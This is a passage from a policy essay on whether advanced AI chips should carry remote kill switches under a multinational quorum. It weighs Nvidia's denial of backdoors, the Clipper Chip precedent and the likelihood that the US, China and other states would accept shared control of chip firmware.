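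Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., repeated the denial in August, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In Nvidia's statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber called built-in kill switches a gift to hackers and compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He argued that good security uses several layers so that no single weakness can shut down a system. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to reassure China, where it expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s.

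A quorum would partly address this concern because it would be public and would not depend on a single key. Splitting the keys also follows Nvidia's advice to use several layers of protection.

A quorum would not prevent design errors, though. The Clipper Chip, Nvidia's main historical example, was closer to a quorum than Nvidia's statement suggests. The US government planned to split the key to each device between two federal agencies. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could evade the government's access through a weakness in the chip's protocol, without obtaining either half of the key. The split also did little to reassure people who distrusted the government, since both agencies belonged to it.

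The parking-brake comparison also applies when several parties share control of the chips. A driver has no more say over the brake when five dealers share the remote control than when one dealer holds it. A chip owner's government might hold one of the keys, but the other states could outvote it.

Leaving out the kill switch doesn't remove the underlying problem. China could not easily confirm Nvidia's denial that its chip had one, because the chip's design and firmware are proprietary. A firmware update based on a design like Petrie's might also add a kill switch after the chip is sold. Buyers who want to rule out both possibilities need open designs, inspection and shared control of updates, which are also the safeguards a quorum needs.

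This reply is a stronger argument for shared control of firmware than for an off-switch. Adding the switch is worthwhile only if it is more likely to prevent a disaster than to cause one. Limiting the switch to large AI data centres would exclude most of the hospital scanners and traffic systems that Nvidia says use its chips.

### Would states accept shared control?

In recent work, Ansari rates remote disablement as politically speculative. He notes that even the International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for an AI inspectorate, works with its members' consent and cannot switch off their nuclear plants. He also cites a model of export controls in which very strict rules backfire by encouraging the rival to develop its own technology. A state that disliked a chip quorum could likewise make its own chips, over which the quorum would have no power.

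Gomes is more hopeful. He considers adoption a bigger obstacle than technology, but argues that the leading AI states might accept verification in their chips out of self-interest. In his view, the alternative is conflicting rules, and companies tend to prefer a common standard when rules diverge too far. Nearly 200 countries adopted international aviation standards for similar reasons. He adds that chipmakers might gain access to more markets if governments trusted the safeguards in their products.

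These are good reasons to agree on technical standards and inspections, but weaker reasons to let rivals vote on whether a country's data centres may run. Aviation standards don't let other countries switch off an aircraft's engines.

American policy is moving towards control by the United States alone. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, though Congress had not yet passed it. The act would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and tell the government if they suspect diversion, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains, but it would not let anyone disable the chips.

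Foster plans to propose a bill in 2027 that would make advanced chips verify an operating licence before they connect, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). If the US government alone issued those licences, it would have the power that China's regulator asked about in 2025. China might then find a quorum more attractive than it does now, because the alternative would be sole US control.

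China would still have to accept that three other states could stop its chips. It could ask for a veto over any shutdown on its own territory, as major states would probably do under FlexHEG. But the United States would want the same veto, and then neither could use the quorum to stop a dangerous project in the other's data centres.
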